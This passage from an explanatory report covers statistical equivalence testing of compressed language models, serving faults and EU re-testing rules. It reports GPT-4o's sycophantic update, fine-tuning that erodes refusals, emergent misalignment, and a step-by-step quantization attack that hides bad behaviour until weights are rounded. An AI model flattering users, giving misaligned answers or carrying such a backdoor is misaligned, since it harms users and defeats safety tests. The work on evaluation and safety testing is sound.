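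A small test can fail to show either a difference or equivalence. Singh compared two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems. One copy missed about 91 problems that the other solved, and solved about 85 that the other missed. For a single test with those counts, the McNemar statistic is 0.2, which is too small to show a difference. But the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −2.8 to +1.6 points, so the test doesn't show that the copies are equivalent within 2 points either.

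Most comparisons in public test records show neither equivalence nor a significant difference. In Singh's survey, among comparisons that used volunteers' copies of older models, 4.9% showed equivalence within 2 points, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69.2% showed neither. Among comparisons that used one company's newer copies, 77.7% showed neither.

Whether two versions count as equivalent can depend on the tolerance. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, compared 15 pairs of test conditions with 530 dialogues in each condition. Three pairs were equivalent within 5 points, and all 15 within 10. A tester who chooses the tolerance after seeing the results can often get the answer they want.

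### The sample-size formula

Each item contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the net difference. If gains and losses are equally likely, the variance of this contribution equals the churn, so the standard error of the net difference over n items is √(churn/n).

Take the simpler, one-sided question first: is the new version less than m worse? To pass, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above −m. If the versions are equally accurate, the observed difference has an 80% chance of being higher than 0.842 standard errors below zero. The tolerance therefore has to span 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors for the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing. This gives

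n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / m² ≈ 6.18 × churn / m²

With churn of 0.14 and a tolerance of 2 points (m = 0.02), the tester needs 2,164 items. A tolerance of 1 point requires 8,656, because halving the tolerance quadruples the number of items.

Singh says the two-sided test needs this many items for 80% power, but these figures are too low. The test requires the observed difference to stay clear of both limits, and that difference stays within 0.842 standard errors of zero only 60% of the time. Lakens replaces 0.842 with 1.282 when the true difference is zero, as does Shieh (2016) in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*. This raises the multiplier from 6.18 to 8.56 and the requirement to 2,998 items for 2 points and 11,990 for 1 point.

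Singh's figures are still correct for showing only that a compressed model isn't more than 2 points worse. Showing that two versions are equivalent, meaning neither is more than 2 points worse than the other, takes about 39% more items.

### Why the same items should go to both versions

If each version answered its own random sample of questions, one sample might be easier than the other. Each version would then add p(1 − p) to the variance of the difference per question, where p is its accuracy. If both versions are 49% accurate, the total is 0.50. Giving them the same questions cancels the differences in difficulty and leaves a variance of 0.14, which is the churn.

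The table shows how many items are needed for a tolerance of 2 points. The churn is each benchmark's median in Singh's survey. The one-sided and unpaired figures are Singh's, and the two-sided figures use the larger multiplier.

| Benchmark | Churn | One-sided | Two-sided | One-sided, separate items for each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 719 | 7,617 |
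| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,037 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2,671 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 2,998 | 7,727 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 7,722 |

A test's difficulty affects the number of items needed only through churn, which is how often answers change between right and wrong. GPQA is harder than MMLU, with the original models' median accuracy at 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU, but it needs only about a third as many items because fewer of its answers changed.

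These figures don't compare the two benchmarks fairly, however. Judging by the numbers of comparisons in Singh's tables, all the MMLU results came from the volunteers' copies of older models, and all the GPQA results came from the company's newer copies. Much of the difference in churn may therefore come from the models and compression methods.

Churn can also vary widely on one benchmark. The survey's median for MMLU-Pro was 5.3%, but Kübler and colleagues measured 20.6% for a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B that wrote out its answers. At that rate, a two-sided test for equivalence within 2 points needs about 4,400 items. Testers should therefore measure churn by running their own two versions on a small sample of items before deciding how many to use in the full test.

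Kübler and colleagues reduced the number of test questions further by removing those whose results rarely change. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with random sampling and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86–89% of those whose results changed in two compressed versions. The net difference is larger on the remaining questions, so the tolerance has to increase to match. If half the questions are removed, a 2-point difference on the full test becomes about 4 points on the shorter one.

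### When the true difference isn't zero

If the versions really do differ, the test has less room before it reaches the tolerance. For a true difference d that is not very close to zero, Shieh's approximation for independent groups carries over to paired items as

n ≈ 6.18 × churn / (m − |d|)²

| True difference | Items needed for a tolerance of 2 points, with churn of 14% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,998 |
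| 0.5 points | about 3,850 |
| 1 point | about 8,660 |
| 1.5 points | about 34,600 |

If the true difference is 2 points or more, no number of items will give a good chance of passing the equivalence test, as intended. A tester who expects a small loss should include it when calculating how many items are needed, since a plan that assumes no difference could leave the result undecided.

### An audit of published claims

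Singh examined how developers support claims that a compressed model is practically as good as the original. The claims came from model descriptions, software companies' documentation and research papers on compression methods. Singh excluded one of the 17 claims because its recorded wording did not appear in the source, which left 16.

None of the 16 sources declared a tolerance in advance. Ten described the difference only in words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result. Three released item-by-item results for other tasks, but none did so for the tasks behind its claim, so outsiders cannot calculate churn or repeat a paired test on those tasks.

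Five claims lacked the information or the kind of score that Singh's calculation needed. For the other 11, Singh applied a tolerance of 2 points and estimated churn from similar comparisons in the survey. Ten of these had enough test items. The exception was the GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 items but needed an estimated 2,010. With lower but plausible values for churn, the requirement falls to 1,364, which the paper meets. Using the larger two-sided multiplier with those same values raises the requirement to about 1,890, slightly more than the paper used.

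The audit found that most of the evaluations it could check were large enough, but that their authors had not set a standard for the results to meet. It did not test whether the claims were true, and 16 sources are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

### The noise floor

Rerunning an unchanged model produces some churn, called the noise floor, because of the numerical differences between runs described earlier. When Kübler and colleagues repeated a run of Llama-3.1 8B with the same command, 1.3% of items changed between right and wrong. Changing the software, the type of GPU or the number of GPUs caused 2.4–2.8% of items to change.

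The number of decisions that change when the same model is rerun depends on the system. Khan and Tiwari reran their small decision model in 32-bit arithmetic with different batch sizes and a different order of items, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed.

Testers don't need to subtract the noise floor when comparing accuracy. As long as numerical noise turns right answers wrong about as often as it turns wrong answers right, it adds churn without shifting the net difference. Testers need more items, but McNemar's test and the equivalence test both still work. Kübler and colleagues' test did not flag any of their four reruns.

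The floor matters when the claim is about churn or flips. Blagojevich and Sunderland measure how often each compressed copy's answers differ from the original's in the same software, and how often they change when the compressed copy is restarted. The excess is the first rate minus the second, and they calculate its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test items. For the FP8 copy of the smaller model, 51 of 2,400 answers differed from the original's and 5 changed after a restart, an excess of 1.92 percentage points with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 2.50.

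One restart may not be enough to measure the floor, which is the number of answers that differ between runs of the same copy. When the NVFP4 copy of the larger model was started three times, two of the runs differed from each other on 4 answers, but each differed from the third on 22.

Subtraction also doesn't show which flips the compression caused, because two sources of change can cancel out on the same item. The FP8 copy differed from the original on 51 answers when both ran in the same software, but only 47 when the original ran in different software.

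Identifying which individual questions changed requires asking each one repeatedly. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive GPT models the same 900 questions, 50 times per model. They counted a question as changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. To estimate how many questions would appear to change by chance, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed questions on any benchmark, while the real upgrades changed 12–24% of questions. The method also applies to small weight changes, but the percentages don't, because those upgrades replaced whole models.

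### How scoring rules can change the result

Two scoring rules gave the same GSM8K replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%, the lower score coming from the rule that checked the format more strictly. That rule required a number straight after a row of hash marks and rejected replies that put a dollar sign before the number.

In a follow-up on 200 problems, Singh found that switching between two standard rules changed the result of 45.5% of items, always in the same direction. Compressing the model changed 28.7% on average, and turning off chat formatting changed 32.0%. These figures come from one small model, but they show that a mismatch in test settings can change more results than compression does.

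*MisconceptDialogue* used McNemar's test to compare two scoring rules on the same 2,250 dialogues. A strict text match failed 949 dialogues that a judge passed, and passed 67 that the judge failed. The test statistic was 765.7, which is very strong evidence that the rules differ.

Even when both versions are scored by the same rule, the conclusion can still depend on which rule the tester chose. Xu and Wu scored GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an instruction-following test. The newer model was 3.9 points worse under strict scoring but only 0.04 points worse under looser scoring that ignored some formatting differences. The strict result is the relevant one for a company whose software rejects badly formatted replies.

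A significant loss can also come from the software that runs the model. Kübler and colleagues saw a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model score 17.7% instead of 57.2%. A spot check in other software showed a much smaller loss, so they suspected a bug.

### A five-line reporting standard

Singh proposes that anyone who calls a compressed model equivalent to its original should do five things:

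1. Declare a tolerance before the test.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that tolerance.
3. Report churn next to the net accuracy difference.
4. Compare the number of items tested with the number required.
5. Release the result for every item.

The standard doesn't determine the right tolerance. A loss of 1 point may be harmless in a chatbot and unacceptable in a system that screens medical records. The sample-size tables apply only to answers marked right or wrong. For graded scores, Singh suggests replacing churn with the variance of the score differences, but has not tested this. The items also need to be independent, because ten questions about one passage provide less evidence than ten about different passages.

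A developer who tests many compressed versions and releases one that passes needs a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 versions that were all slightly beyond the tolerance. When each was tested at the 5% level, one of these versions was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the versions reduced this to 3.0%. The developer can also choose one version using separate data and test only that one.

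A rule that a single version must pass every category doesn't need such a correction, because one harmful category is enough to block the version. But each category needs enough items of its own, and a good version becomes more likely to fail at least one category as the number of categories grows.

A version can meet the equivalence standard and still differ from the original on many items. If 30% of items change between right and wrong (a churn of 30%), about 6,400 items are enough for an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate versions are equivalent within 2 points. Someone who depends on individual answers should therefore also set a limit on churn and test it. For example, if 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen items change, the tester can be 95% confident that the churn between those two runs is below about 2.9% for items of that kind.

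## When test results can be carried over to a changed model

An equivalence test compares two versions of a model under the conditions of one experiment. Someone who compresses a model, fine-tunes it or moves it to new servers has to decide more broadly which earlier results still hold, including measures of quality, such as accuracy on a benchmark, and of safety, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

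### Faults in serving an unchanged model

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers for weeks before the company found out why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that ran the models. The stored weights had not changed, so comparing the weight files would not have revealed the faults.

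The first fault began on August 5, when some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised the share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some people had many bad replies while others had none.

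On August 25, a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips caused another fault, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.

The last fault was in the code that selects the next token, and it had a longer history:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler ran some operations in 32-bit arithmetic, so different steps could disagree about which token ranked first. The engineers added a workaround.
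2. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround.
3. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

Anthropic confirmed this last fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

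Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group. The company says these missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

An average can easily hide a fault like the first one. Suppose misrouted requests were 20 points less accurate than the rest. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.16 points. That is too small to detect on a 10,000-item benchmark with 10% churn, where the standard error of the net difference is about 0.3 points. If 16% were misrouted, the loss would be 3.2 points, which is easy to detect, but only if the test requests pass through the faulty routing.

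Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

The faults also differed by platform. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the two TPU faults did not affect outside platforms. A quality result for a model on one platform might therefore not hold for the same model on another.

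Other changes outside the weights can also alter behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the chatbot Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message.

### Refusals can change while capability scores hold

Changes to the weights can also alter behaviour in ways that a developer's tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its automated evaluations and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy.

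Researchers had already found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models and gave them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the replies with the worst score. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions.

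| Model | Most harmful replies before | Most harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |

Deliberate attacks were cheap. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction.

Both models are now old, but later work found the same weakness in stronger ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the requests in the training data said the insecure code was for teaching, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. The amount of training therefore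 can't explain the difference in behaviour.

Chen and colleagues found a harmful fine-tuning direction in Qwen2.5-7B that destroyed the model's refusals but spared its other abilities. This is the clearest evidence that refusals can change independently.

Some fine-tuning does less damage than this. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully, they cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% with no loss of usefulness. They counted unsafe replies by searching for keywords, a crude measure, and 5% may still be too many for a public service. But their result means that one developer's safety loss is a poor predictor of another's, even when both train on similar data.

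### Safety tests of compressed models

The evidence on compression is more reassuring. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression methods to three language models and tested eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models rounded to 4 bits largely kept the original models' results, and some improved on ethics and fairness. Rounding to 3 bits or pruning half the weights did considerable harm.

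The 2026 comparison of chat models with their 8-bit copies, described earlier, also found no shift in the overall rate, although the verdicts on some prompts changed. An unchanged rate is less reassuring about safety than about accuracy. Suppose a compressed model receives 1,000 dangerous requests, answers 25 that the original refused, and refuses 25 that the original answered. The refusal rate stays the same, but if one of the new answers contains instructions for a weapon, a new refusal elsewhere doesn't make up for it. People comparing models for safety should therefore report new failures separately and have someone read them.

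Compression can also be a means of attack. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* how to build a model that behaves well until someone rounds its weights:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to behave badly and rounds it.
2. The attacker works out the range within which each weight can move without changing its rounded value. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for example, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2.
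3. The attacker trains the bad behaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight within its range.

The published model passes safety tests, but rounding its weights brings back the bad version. Ordinary rounding is very unlikely to do this by accident. But someone who downloads a model from an unknown source and plans to run a rounded copy can't rely on safety tests of the full-precision weights.

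### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how large the modification must be. The European Commission (2025) filled this gap with guidelines in July 2025.

A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause). The indicative test in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, measured as the total number of calculations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a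 model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

This test measures how much training compute went into the change. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original compute corresponds to about 5 trillion further tokens. One pass through ten examples of 500 tokens each is a billionth of that amount. Simple rounding involves no training, so even 3-bit rounding would fall below the limit.

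The Commission set the limit so high because it wanted to identify changes so large that the original provider could not reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. It acknowledged that few current modifications would qualify. The limit was meant to decide who has legal duties, not whether old safety results still hold, so a company that stays below it cannot conclude from this that its fine-tuned model refuses the same requests as the original.

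A company above the limit has to document only its own modification, including any new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on the full duties for such models, including risk assessment.

The guidelines treat a provider's own changes differently. They count everything the provider does to the model after the start of the main training run, including quantization, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout that lifecycle and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. A compressed copy made by the provider can therefore legally be the same model and still need new tests.

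The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail.

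### Reusing results under the EU Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code requires a provider to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model, but the provider need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points that it defines itself, for example after a certain time or amount of training.

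The Code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have been through a full assessment with acceptable results, and the provider must know enough about how it works. For each risk, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
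- The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard a minor increase that adds no material risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies does not need evaluation by independent outside experts, and its provider does not have to publish a summary of its safety report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large model and two smaller ones together. If the developer shows that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller ones, it has little left to do for them.

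The Code treats each version as a separate model in these comparisons, so a provider could compare a compressed copy with its original. The only scores the Code requires for the comparison are capability scores, and the copy's must be no higher than the original's. A copy that had lost some ability and some of its refusals would meet that condition. The loss of refusals would matter under the last condition, but only if the provider knew about it. A provider that tests capabilities but not refusals could therefore technically meet all three conditions with a less safe model.

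Other parts of the Code make this less likely. Providers must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error, and their full assessments must test safeguards against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. But the Code doesn't say how large a "negligible" margin is, so the provider in effect sets its own tolerance. Martino Lena criticizes this kind of discretion more generally, because providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

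A separate rule in the Code does cover behaviour, requiring the provider to update its safety report if a model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools change materially, for instance through further training. When the change is deliberate, the provider must finish the update and a full assessment before release. But someone has to notice a change in behaviour before judging it material. Detecting accidental changes, such as the Claude faults, depends on monitoring after release, for which the Code suggests user feedback and reporting channels. The AI Office discussed how data from real use could add to pre-release tests at a July 2026 meeting, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

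The experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Most people who compress or fine-tune an open model are outside the Code and below the one-third limit, although they may have other duties for the products they build with it.

### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies have also written rules for when a model needs new evaluations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in training methods. The policy also called for an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

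OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards did not address. It included compressed "distilled" models and small updates if their capabilities rose unexpectedly. Developers revise these policies often, but both examples are meant to catch a model that has become able to do something dangerous. Neither threshold would detect a model that had the same abilities but refused less often.

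| Rule | What leads to new duties or tests | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for modifiers | More than a third of the original training compute | Size of the change |
| EU Code, similarly safe models | Higher benchmark scores, or a known difference that adds risk | Capability, plus behaviour if the provider knows it has changed |
| EU Code, report updates | A material change in abilities, tendencies or tools | Capability and behaviour, with no numerical limit |
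| Anthropic's policy (2024) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | Size, as a sign of capability |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | A plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability | Capability |

### How much to test again

The argument for repeating every test is that the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. A few training examples can remove a model's refusals, and in the insecure-code experiment, training changed the model's answers on subjects unrelated to the training data. A developer who repeated only the tests that seemed relevant would have had little reason to ask that model about enslaving humans. Even repeating every test would have missed the problem with GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for that behaviour.

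Full re-testing is slow. The European Commission's Code lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. If every compressed copy and every repair had to wait that long, developers would take longer to fix known faults, including some that affect safety. More tests also produce more false alarms. With 50 independent tests at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 92% chance of failing at least one. Staff who investigate such failures after every minor update may stop taking them seriously.

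Testing some changes less than others is defensible if the amount of testing depends on measured behaviour. A developer can run a short, fixed set of safety and quality tests after every change, however small, and repeat the full evaluation if the results differ from before. The short set should check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, whether it refuses harmless ones, and how well it performs ordinary tasks. These tests should run on the same servers, software and settings that customers will use.

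Some results are safer to carry over than others. If the original model could not do a dangerous task even after serious efforts to elicit the ability, a 4-bit copy made in good faith is unlikely to do it either. This inference is weaker after fine-tuning, which can add abilities. Refusal rates should not be carried over after fine-tuning at all. A developer who changes the server software has reason to repeat quality tests even though the weights are identical.

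The short test also has to be large enough for the risk. If a changed model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than about 1% of such requests. A service that receives 100,000 of them a month could still give up to about 1,000 harmful answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no failures. Neither estimate applies to attackers who search for wording that works.
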